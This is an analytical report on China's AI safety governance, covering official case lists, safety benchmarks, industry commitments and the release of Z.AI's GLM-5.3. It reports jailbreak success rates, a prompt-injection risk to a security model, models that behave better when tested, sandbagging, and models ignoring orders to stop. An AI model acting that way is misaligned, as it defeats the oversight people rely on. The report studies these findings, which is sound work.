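An entry from the power company State Grid Hunan is closer to AI safety, although it is about running the grid. Its AI dispatcher, Guangming, suggests how to move electricity demand from one part of the grid to another, and shows the route, the change in load and the effect on important customers. A human dispatcher has to approve the plan before the system switches any circuits. TC260 recommends this kind of control for high-risk operations by agents.

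Chen and Qing report that dispatchers accept more than 90 per cent of Guangming's suggestions. This may mean that the suggestions are good, or that busy staff have stopped examining them closely. State Grid could test this by inserting faulty plans into a training exercise and counting how many the dispatchers approve.

Local governments also select their own cases. The first twelve entries in Chongqing's 2025 list of outstanding AI application cases (*重庆市2025年度优秀人工智能应用场景案例公示名单*) include fire safety in high-rise buildings and an "AI digital police officer" from a district police bureau. Here too, *anquan* mostly means using AI to protect the public.

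### A call devoted to data security

On 8 August 2025, the National Data Administration, which oversees policy on the use of data, issued its own call for cases of "secure data circulation". The term means that organisations share or trade data without leaks, misuse or breaches of the law.

| | MIIT's AI cases | National Data Administration's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies, public institutions, associations, universities and research institutes | Companies only |
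| Subject | 27 categories, mostly AI technology and its uses | Seven tasks in secure data circulation |
| Who recommended | Local industry departments, while central state-owned companies recommended their own cases | Local data departments, with up to ten cases each |
| Written material | Application form and a summary of up to 300 characters | Up to 2,000 characters of text and 3,000 of attachments |
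| Selection | Expert review, then a period for objections | Expert review, then publication |

The seven tasks include preventing misuse, protecting personal data and settling who is responsible for security. The National Data Administration's notice encouraged companies to write about data used for AI. Each applicant had to describe a specific difficulty in complying with the rules and how it had solved it, with measurable results where possible. For example, an insurer that let an AI developer train on its claims records could describe how it removed names, limited access and divided responsibility for a leak. Another insurer could learn much more from that account than from a 300-character description of a successful product.

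The rules still favoured success. A project had to be complete and to have brought economic or social benefits, and applicants needed a clean record in security, quality and other areas for the past three years. A company that had suffered a serious leak and rebuilt its defences would probably have been ineligible, even though its lessons might have been the most useful. Local officials also had to check that each case was suitable for public release, a sensible precaution against helping attackers that gave companies another reason to leave out their weaknesses.

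### Why authorities use cases

Companies can learn a practice from representative cases before a standard for it exists. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that defences for AI systems were still exploratory and that testing them was becoming harder. A company that has to secure a model now cannot wait for TC260 to finish its planned standard for assessing developers. It can instead use a description of what another company did, as long as the two companies face similar problems.

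Officials also use cases to show what they favour. MIIT's 27 categories include AI chips, open-source communities and firms that help Chinese AI companies expand abroad. An applicant can read them as a list of what the ministry wants to encourage. A government policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, sets a target of popularising 500 "typical application scenarios". Lists of successful projects help officials find such scenarios and show progress.

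Local governments have their own reasons to take part. SelectShandong's *16 Cases in Shandong Included in MIIT's List of Typical AI Application* (2026) reports that the province had the third-most entries in the country. Hualong's *全国典型案例！重庆13个人工智能应用案例入选* (2026) publicises 13 entries from Chongqing. Such competition encourages local officials to look for useful projects but gives them little reason to reject doubtful ones.

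Publicity can also come before the selection is final. Phoenix Hunan's *湖南制造变“智造”！7项人工智能典型案例入选“国家队”名单* (2026) announced on 25 June that seven local cases had joined the "national team". The objection period had six days left, and the list's title did not include the phrase "national team".

### From "recognised" to "secure"

A hazard-detection system's place on MIIT's list does little to show that the system is secure. A chemical plant manager who relied on the list for that would be assuming that the company's figures are true, reflect typical performance and reveal how often the system fails. The manager would also be assuming that the experts examined security and that the system has changed little since their review. The selection process gives little support to any of these assumptions.

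The applicants supplied the evidence. An expert reading an application can spot an implausible number or a badly designed system, but not an accident that the applicant left out. Even if Zhantong's customer in Hunan did have nearly a third fewer accidents, a reviewer would need to know more before crediting the AI, including whether the factories employed fewer people that year, whether inspectors visited more often and what happened at similar parks without the system.

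Selecting successes can make even a useless system look good. For example, 300 industrial parks might each average 30 accidents a year, with accidents occurring independently, and all install a system that has no effect. Accidents would still fall by a third or more from one year to the next in about 7 per cent of the parks, purely by chance. About 20 parks could then apply with impressive and accurate figures. The other 280 would have less reason to apply, so the experts might never see the results showing that the improvement was due to chance.

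The published figures also leave out failures. In Hunan, the 98 per cent covers only the hazards that the system reported, not those it missed. Assuming all 5,000 reports were correct, the system would have found about 91 per cent of hazards if it missed another 500, and only half if it missed 5,000. The park would report the same 98 per cent in both cases. The figure also does not show whether an intruder could switch off the warnings or watch the camera feeds.

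The evidence also becomes weaker with age. Applications closed in December 2025 and the final list appeared in July 2026. A developer could have replaced its model several times in between. Neither the application rules nor the final notice requires another review after an update, sets an expiry date or explains how MIIT would remove a case that later goes wrong.

Recognition still means that someone has used the system, that the company has put its name to its claims and, usually, that local officials have looked at the application. But if the reviewers did not examine security, they will have selected insecure products almost as readily as secure ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of the applicants' products are secure, and that a secure product has a 10 per cent chance of selection against 8 per cent for an insecure one. The share of secure products on the list would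 then be 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.024), or about 74 per cent, so the manager would have learned very little about a product's security from its selection.

The police have made a similar point about the CAC's filing, which does require a security assessment. Lianhe Zaobao reported that on 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau described filing as a market-entry procedure that did not prove a service was safe. Its inspectors had visited companies whose AI models and services were already filed or registered, and found that over 60 per cent had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. More than 200 services lacked proof that they had met the requirements for graded network protection. A place on a list that requires no security test therefore cannot establish that a service is secure either.

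### Teaching and certifying

The National Data Administration says in its notice that it will publish representative cases for others to learn from, so an official could fairly argue that nobody promised certification. A certifier tests a particular version of a product against published criteria, states what the certificate covers and for how long, and can withdraw it. CAICT's certificates for models come closer to this than any list of cases does.

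The reply is right about the purpose of the lists. MIIT was choosing examples for others to learn from, and it could do that without testing every other case in the country. Its lack of interest in failures is harder to defend on these grounds, because failures are useful for teaching. A plant manager who wants to copy the Hunan system needs to know which hazards it misses, how many false alarms the staff have to check and what went wrong when the park installed it.

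MIIT also calls for more support and large-scale adoption, which goes beyond learning from the cases. If officials buy a system or fund its expansion because it is on the list, the selection affects decisions about risk and should rest on better evidence. The ministry could ask future applicants for their failure rates and the results of an outside security test without turning the selection into certification. Once TC260 finishes its standard for assessing AI security capability, applicants and reviewers will have common criteria.

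### How NSFOCUS advertised its listing

The Chinese security company NSFOCUS shows how a company can overstate the recognition it receives. The organisers of the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai included one of its projects in a collection of case studies on the use of large models. NSFOCUS (2024) announced this on 12 July 2024 under a headline that called the company "Recognized as a Leading Innovator". In the text, it wrote only that its case "has been featured" in the collection, which it called a "prestigious recognition". It did not name anyone at the conference who had described it as a leading innovator.

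NSFOCUS's NSFGPT is a language model that helps security staff handle the many alerts from their networks. It filters out unimportant alerts, judges whether an attack is real, looks for the attacker's route and recommends a response. The company has connected it to tools that can contain an attack with one click. These functions could save a lot of time, but NSFOCUS published no test results with the announcement, so customers cannot tell how many real attacks the model wrongly dismisses.

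NSFGPT may be vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads network data that attackers have partly written. A hidden instruction in that data might tell it to treat an intrusion as harmless. A customer could check this by mixing known attacks into ordinary traffic, counting the missed attacks and false alarms, and repeating the test with hidden instructions added.

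## Programmes that test AI models for safety

Safety tests measure how a model responds to questions or tasks, whereas companies applying to become representative cases describe their own products. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Concordia AI all run safety tests, separately from those that companies must carry out for a CAC filing. None of the four can block a release, so their influence depends on what they publish and whom they persuade.

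### What a safety test measures

A capability test measures what a model can do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, testers hide a piece of text on a vulnerable computer and the model has to break in to read it. A refusal test measures how often the model declines plain requests for help with something harmful. In an attack test, testers disguise the request, perhaps as academic research, to get past the model's safeguards. Such a disguise is called a jailbreak, and the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer is the attack success rate. Other tests examine how a model behaves when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it lies under pressure or obeys an order to stop.

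These tests can rank the same models differently. A small model that agrees to write malicious software but cannot make it work will fail a refusal test while posing little danger. A much stronger model might refuse 95 of 100 such requests but write working programs for the other five.

Refusal and attack tests can also give conflicting results. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Chinese and American models with plain requests and then with five jailbreak methods. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for seven of the models.

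| Model | General subjects, plain | General subjects, disguised | Science, plain | Science, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.3 | 11.1 | 29.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 23.9 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 33.1 | 23.3 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 23.9 | 55.3 |

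On general subjects, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave a harmful answer to about one plain request in 300 but to one disguised request in nine. On scientific subjects, it ranked worst of 13 models with plain requests and third best with disguised ones, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from best with plain requests to eleventh with disguised ones.

Tong and colleagues think that many models have learned to avoid forbidden words without recognising harmful intentions, so they answer harmful requests that don't contain those words. This would explain Qwen3-Max's results on general subjects, but not why disguising a scientific request made the model less likely to give a harmful answer.

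### CAICT's tests and certificates

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and runs it with the AIIA, which helps to persuade companies to take part. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register their models and products for a first batch of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists five categories and picks out a test from each:

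| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal safety of AI | Safety of models that write code |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing models |
| AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| Security work done with AI | Automated security tests of or by agents |
| AI infrastructure | How much coding an AI does on its own |

A certificate therefore means little to a customer who does not know its category. A phone maker could pass the smartphone test with a model never tested for its ability to write malicious software. The coding-autonomy test seems to measure capability, and a high score could please a software company but worry people concerned about AI that improves itself.

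Because registration is voluntary, a company that expects a poor result can stay away. So even if every participant earned a certificate, Chinese models in general might be much less safe than those tested. CAICT can partly correct for this by testing open-weight models without asking their developers. Certificates would also be more useful to customers if they listed the model's version, its scores and the test date.

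The benchmark's published results have varied in scope. The first version included questions on an AI's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In May 2025 CAICT published an update covering only hallucination. All fifteen language models in that test gave false output more than 10 per cent of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. CAICT puts the rate above 30 per cent for models that also handle images. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, then corrected himself when he found CAICT's detailed tests of coding models.

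AI Safety in China reported that CAICT acknowledges a difference in focus: foreign evaluators look more at frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators look at whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. In its governance report, CAICT also admits that the industry has not agreed on test methods, data sets or measures, which makes different organisations' results hard to compare. This is a serious weakness because companies advertise their scores.

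### The test of fifteen coding models

In July 2025 CAICT graded 15 open-source models that can write code. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. One model received the best grade, "controllable risk". Three were low risk, nine medium and two high.

The testers set three kinds of task. In text-to-code tasks, they described a program in words and the model wrote it. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of more advanced prompt attacks. In code-to-code tasks, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. In code-to-text tasks, where a model explains existing code, CAICT found errors but less potential for misuse.

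An attacker who fails can try again. Ten independent attempts, each with a 9.5 per cent chance of producing ready-to-use attack code, would give an attacker about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one. But a refusal rate measured over single requests makes a model look safer than it would be against someone who keeps trying.

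CAICT's tests covered malfunction, such as faulty or invented code, and misuse, such as malware. Neither ChinAI nor AI Safety in China explains how much each part counted towards the grade or what score separated medium from high risk. This matters because a model that writes buggy accounting software might receive the same grade as one that writes effective malware, although buggy software mainly endangers the model's user and malware mainly endangers other people.

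ChinAI reports that CAICT anonymised most of its results. A company cannot tell from the totals whether the model it has installed is one of the two high-risk ones. Readers also cannot tell whether both came from the same developer, whether larger models did better than smaller ones, or whether anyone has since corrected the problem. Outside researchers can download any of the models but cannot check a grade without knowing which model received it.

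Companies may be more willing to join a voluntary programme if a bad result stays private, and publishing a model's name might help attackers choose a tool. These reasons for anonymity are weaker for models that CAICT could download without permission and that attackers could test themselves. CAICT could give developers their results privately, allow them a few weeks to respond and then publish the names.

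Anonymity also makes trends hard to interpret. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers) released in 2025 showed a 200 per cent rise in harmful output under attack. The rate therefore tripled, but without the model's name or the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether it rose from 1 per cent to 3 per cent or from 30 per cent to 90 per cent.

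CAICT does sometimes name the model it tests. With Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, it found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. A test of final answers alone would have missed this. Peking University researchers found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree made R1 reason without stopping, so anyone could waste its operator's computing power with a single sentence.

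### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI attaches an action to each risk level, whereas CAICT's grades only describe the risk. Testers compare a model with two thresholds, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, the developer can release the model and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control the release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

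The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a page by AI45Lab's safety group, divides risks into four domains by source. Misuse comes from malicious people, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine the people supervising it. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgement in systems such as critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between widespread AI and existing institutions.

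The laboratory tests models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks, through capture-the-flag exercises and autonomous attacks
- biology and chemistry, through dangerous knowledge and the ability to find faults in laboratory procedures
- persuasion and manipulation of people or other models
- scheming, which includes lying under pressure and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test)
- AI research and development outside people's control
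- self-replication, including both the ability and the tendency of a model to copy itself
- fraud by several agents working together

In the first round of tests, in 2025, every model fell in the green or yellow zone. The laboratory and Concordia AI drew the lines between the zones, and the result is reassuring only if they drew them in the right places, because a red line set too high would also keep every model out of the red zone.

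The laboratory updated its results in February 2026 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The update leaves out two of the seven areas: biology and chemistry, and fraud by groups of agents. It therefore provides no new evidence about a danger on which Chinese officials have said relatively little. Its cyberattack scenarios are more complex than before, and it also measures how well one model can persuade another.

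The update also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it adds to its memory and tools. For example, an agent might save and reuse a shortcut that skipped a security check because it finished the task faster. Developers would have to test the agent again after it had been working for a while, even though its underlying model would be the same one that passed the test before release. The laboratory also tried out safeguards against the risks it studied, which makes the work more useful to developers than a ranking alone.

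The laboratory has released tools for others to use. DeepSafe combines more than 25 test datasets, and DeepScan is for diagnosing the causes of a failure. OpenCompass, its older platform, has hundreds of benchmarks. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a process that combines tests of capability, safety, agent behaviour and tool use throughout a model's life, according to Graylin and colleagues.

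The laboratory developed one of its cyber tests, PACEbench, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The test has models attack networks of several machines protected by real defences. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that seven frontier models could exploit some single flaws but did much worse on larger networks, and that none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The conclusion may have been correct for the seven models tested, but a company could not safely have relied on it for later ones.

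### What ForesightSafety Bench found

Zeng Yi's group at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance built ForesightSafety Bench to cover dangers that most benchmarks miss. It has 20 subject areas divided into 94 narrower risks. Seven "fundamental" areas include privacy, illegal use and risky behaviour by agents. Five "extended" areas cover robots, science, social behaviour, the environment, and catastrophic risks such as loss of control. The other eight cover industries and public services. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

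Most models did well on harmful content and much worse on agents, robots, science and social behaviour. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have spent years training models against content risks and have had less time to deal with the newer risks.

When a person told a model to stop in the middle of a rewarding task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply 2 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed every time. Tong and colleagues call this "goal fixation". Since three models from different developers all failed every time, something in the set-up could also explain the result, such as the form in which the order to stop arrived. Repeating the test with the order worded in several ways would help to show which explanation is right.

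In 3,403 scenarios for robots, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 9 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, at 69 per cent. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never produced harmful content, even under attack. An overall ranking therefore depends heavily on how much weight the robot scenarios receive, so a hospital buying a chatbot and a factory buying a robot need different rankings.

The test of social behaviour includes 140 cases written for the benchmark, 20 for each of seven behaviours. Each case accounts for five percentage points of the score for its behaviour, so small differences between models mean little. In cases about bluffing and feints, most models scored between 85 and 100 per cent, which the benchmark counts as risky. But these cases put models in strategic situations that encourage bluffing, where it may be good play. The results would be more worrying if the models also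 bluffed the people they were working for.

The scientific results need the most caution. With plain requests, all 13 models had failure rates between 23 and 29 per cent, although they came from different developers and behaved very differently under attack. One possible explanation is that the judge, another language model, marked some legitimate scientific answers as harmful. Tong and colleagues suggest instead that ordinary scientific questions can get past safeguards by accident. Human experts could settle the matter by checking a few hundred answers.

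Concordia AI and ForesightSafety Bench both used SOSBench, a set of harmful scientific requests, but their biology results were quite different. Concordia found that 35 per cent of the models it tested refused fewer than a fifth of the biology requests. In ForesightSafety Bench, where the biology score also includes the group's own questions, no model gave harmful answers to more than 34 per cent of plain requests. The two groups tested different models at different times, and their judges may also have set different standards for a harmful answer.

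The published numbers also have smaller problems. In the test of whether models obey an order to stop, the failure rates are listed as 0.09 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 0.11 per cent for Qwen3-Max, but as whole numbers for the other models. These two are probably 9 and 11 per cent, entered as fractions. To test whether people can supervise a model on difficult work, the group used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that researchers normally use to measure capability. GPT-4o had a "violation rate" of 98 per cent, and an older, smaller Qwen model had 20 per cent. It is hard to see how these rates measure supervision.

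The comparison of two DeepSeek models is more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version specialised for long reasoning, gave harmful answers to 11.7 per cent of plain requests on general subjects, compared with 0.3 per cent for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence that stronger reasoning can make a model less safe, but DeepSeek may also have done less safety training on the specialised version. Either way, a company's test results for the ordinary model may not apply to Speciale.

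The group has released the benchmark, so others can repeat its work and correct its mistakes. But developers can also train on the published questions, which would raise their models' scores without necessarily making the models safer. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder.

### How Concordia AI combines capability and safety

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers in China and abroad. The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, then combines them into a risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* says Concordia AI started the platform because developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent checks, and because one-off tests by outsiders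 do not show how risk changes.

A simplified formula, which is not Concordia's own, shows how such an index works. If capability *C* and safety *S* both run from 0 to 100, the risk index *R* could be

*R* = *C* × (1 − *S*/100)

| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 70 | 18 |
| More capable successor | 80 | 70 | 24 |
| Weak model with poor safeguards | 30 | 40 | 18 |
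| Successor after someone removes its safeguards | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The successor and the original are equally good at refusing harmful requests, but the successor's index is a third higher because it can do more when it fails to refuse. Its safety score would have to rise to 77.5 to bring the index back to 18. The original and the weak model have the same index for different reasons, so a developer cannot tell from the index alone what to fix. The last row matters most for open-weight models. If testers measure a model with its safeguards in place, the index will understate the danger from someone who downloads the model and removes the safeguards.

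For the third quarter of 2025, Concordia reported that the highest index reached so far had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Because this measure tracks the record high, it cannot fall when safer models are released. It reflects the risk of the most dangerous available model, not whether typical models are improving. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then declined in the three misuse areas.

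Much of the increase came from capability. Reasoning models scored far higher than others on capability but about the same on safety, as with the successor in the example. Over the year, the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Four models outperformed human experts at finding faults in biological procedures. Safeguards were often weak. When researchers tried 31 jailbreak methods, only 40 per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently.

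Concordia's loss-of-control results rely partly on an honesty test, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on this test, and 30 per cent scored below 50. The test gives a reasonable early warning, but it does not measure whether a model would resist being stopped. Concordia found low risk in all four areas for the GPT family, but the later GPT-5.2 ignored every order to stop in ForesightSafety Bench. Both findings can be correct because they concern different models and different behaviour. Neither test alone is a good measure of loss of control.

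The report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. This is plausible because developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for malware. They have less experience training an agent to stay honest and obedient during long tasks, where failures are also harder to notice.

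Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the Shanghai conference. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". Its summary does not identify the threshold or the models. The new version may account for some of the increase, because harder tests or a new formula can change an index even if the models stay the same. To show how much of the increase came from the models, Concordia would have to score older models with version 2.0 as well.

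### Who the testers depend on

All four testers have ties that could affect their work.

| Tester | Ties that could affect its judgement | Models it can test |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Belongs to MIIT, which promotes the AI industry, and runs the AIIA's secretariat | Products that companies register, and open-source models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Develops its own models, has government support and does commercial work | Its own models at any stage, and others' released models |
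| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Its researchers also work at state research institutions | Released models |
| Concordia AI | Writes safety frameworks with developers | Released models |

CAICT also depends on companies for knowledge. In its governance report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for guidance and support. It tested DeepSeek's R1 with Ant Group, an affiliate of one of DeepSeek's main competitors. The result may be accurate, but a test by an organisation with no competing model would be more convincing.

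Concordia AI does not belong to the state or sell models, but it has some ties to the companies it monitors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Z.AI's engineers know things about releasing an open-weight model that outsiders do not, but they also have an interest in rules that their company can meet. Concordia could reduce doubts about its independence by publishing enough of each GLM model's answers for others to repeat the scoring.

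The Shanghai laboratory's conflict of interest is harder to avoid. Graylin and colleagues argue that training large models gives the laboratory expertise that an outside tester would struggle to acquire. Thorough evaluators need versions of the model saved during training, access to its internal activity and knowledge of how safety training changed it. The laboratory has all of this for its own InternLM models but would need its rivals' cooperation to get it for theirs.

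Testers who see only a finished product also find it hard to tell whether the model or a filter around it makes the product safe, because a test through a company's online interface measures the model together with any outer filter. Tong and colleagues found open models such as DeepSeek and Llama more vulnerable to harmful scientific requests than commercial services. Concordia found the two groups similar overall, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. Filters on the commercial services may explain some of the difference.

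Access to a model's internal activity would also help testers deal with models that recognise tests. CAICT cites research in which reasoning models behaved more safely under evaluation than in ordinary use. It describes ways to detect this, such as disguising a test as routine work or comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer. Outside testers can disguise a test without the developer's help, but they may need its permission to use the other methods. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government promptly.

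## Company commitments and decisions about releasing models

In two voluntary documents, Chinese developers have promised to do some of the safety work that the law leaves to their judgement, such as attacking their own models before release. The industry alliance AIIA published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 with 17 signatories. In July 2025 members of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in international discussions of AI safety, launched an expanded version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework. By then five more companies had signed, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE.

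### What the companies promised

The first five promises are the same in both documents. Under CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a signatory promises to put someone in charge of safety, set up a specialist team and define its own risk baselines. It also promises to red-team each model before releasing or updating it, protect training data from poisoning and customers' data from leaks, test its infrastructure for weaknesses, and tell the public about its models' capabilities, limitations and risks.

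The testing commitment has a large gap, because a company could meet it without checking whether its model can break into a network or help someone grow a dangerous virus. For large models, the drafters asked companies to concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

The sixth promise originally covered research on frontier safety and mentioned agents and robots. In 2025 the drafters dropped those examples and added a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and high-risk situations. None of the promises mentions loss of control or names the frontier fields, although Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the launch about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

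The seventh promise, new in 2025, is to take part in international discussions, share good practice and help educate the public about AI. The drafters evidently had foreign readers in mind, because they call self-discipline essential for winning the trust of society in the Chinese text but of "the international community" in the English one.

### Could an outsider spot a broken promise?

| Promise | Could an outsider tell if a company broke it? |
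|---|---|
| 1. Safety team and risk baselines | Rarely. The company need not name the person in charge or publish the baselines |
| 2. Tests before release or update | Rarely. A dangerous model may be the result of poor tests or of none |
| 3. Data security | Usually only after a leak, or if the model repeats private data |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Partly. A scan can find an open port, but it cannot show whether the company tests its own systems |
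| 5. Transparency | Yes, if the company publishes nothing. The text sets no minimum level of detail |
| 6. Frontier research and misuse | Partly. Research papers are public, but risk assessments need not be |
| 7. International cooperation | Hardly ever. Attending one conference might be enough |

Companies could make the second promise much easier to check without giving away secrets. On release day, they could publish which version they tested, who tested it, how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded. Anyone would notice if this information was missing, and researchers could repeat some of the attacks on an open-weight model.

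CAICT said in 2025 that it would work with the signatories to implement the promises through disclosure and "testing and verification", but it announced no deadline, test method or penalty. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test models, so most of this work falls to CAICT itself.

The first disclosures contain little detail about individual companies. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025, and by July it and the AIIA had published short summaries of 43 common practices on a website. Concordia AI found them rather generic, with no detailed account of what any one company did. On that evidence, none of the 22 signatories could be shown in July 2025 to have kept all their promises, though some may have done so without publishing proof. Decisions about particular models in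 2026 offer better evidence of how developers behave, though each covers only part of what the companies pledged.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI gave subscribers to its coding service access to its new model, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company wrote in the model card, the document that accompanies a model, that these abilities had grown faster than expected.

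GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the gains came from later training. Z.AI reported these results:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw, given a description and the code | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Complete the stages of an attack on 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |

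Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) cautions that these are the manufacturer's own figures, and that a high CyberGym score does not prove that a model can find unknown flaws. Z.AI said that, working with Chinese security teams, it had found 2,436 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, in 269 open-source projects. It set up a public ledger to track them. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 were public at the launch.

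About 98 per cent of the flaws were therefore still secret two weeks before anyone could download the model. Z.AI was notifying the affected projects, which gave them a head start. But two weeks is a short time for volunteers to fix hundreds of serious flaws, and an attacker with the weights might rediscover some of them before they are fixed.

Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reported that Z.AI later removed the ledger, which could have shown how quickly flaws were repaired, and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville took this as a sign that even companies that want to disclose flaws depend on the government's permission.

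Z.AI's licence also requires some companies that sell access to the model to pass a Z.AI security review if their revenue is above a certain level, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). This may influence a large cloud provider, but a criminal will ignore it. The hardware is a bigger obstacle for amateurs, since even a compressed version needs at least 217 GB of memory, though a well-funded group could rent the machines.

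The two-week delay is evidence that Z.AI took the danger seriously, and it gave the company time to see how people used the model while it could still change the safeguards. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards improved, because the published scores measure only what the model can do. To show that the safeguards improved, Z.AI would have to report how often the model helped with attacks before and after the changes, and how often it did so after a tester had deliberately tried to undo them.

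### Removing dangerous abilities

Other companies tried to limit their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot scaled back the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same with Hy4 before releasing it in November 2026, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba's recent models also had weaker offensive abilities. All three companies tried to make their models better at defence, and Alibaba also released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

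Leaving attack methods out of a model's training is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse may still be able to write an attack, so someone who removes the refusals gets the full ability. If the model never learned the method, an attacker has to supply the missing training, which takes data, skill and computing power. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving attack methods out was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no approach could remove all the risk.

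It also makes defenders' work harder, because defence and attack require much of the same knowledge. A company that wants to repair a flaw often needs to demonstrate an attack on it first. All three companies could show that they had balanced these concerns well by letting outsiders test their models on both defence and attack, for example by measuring how many flaws each model finds and how many it can turn into working attacks.

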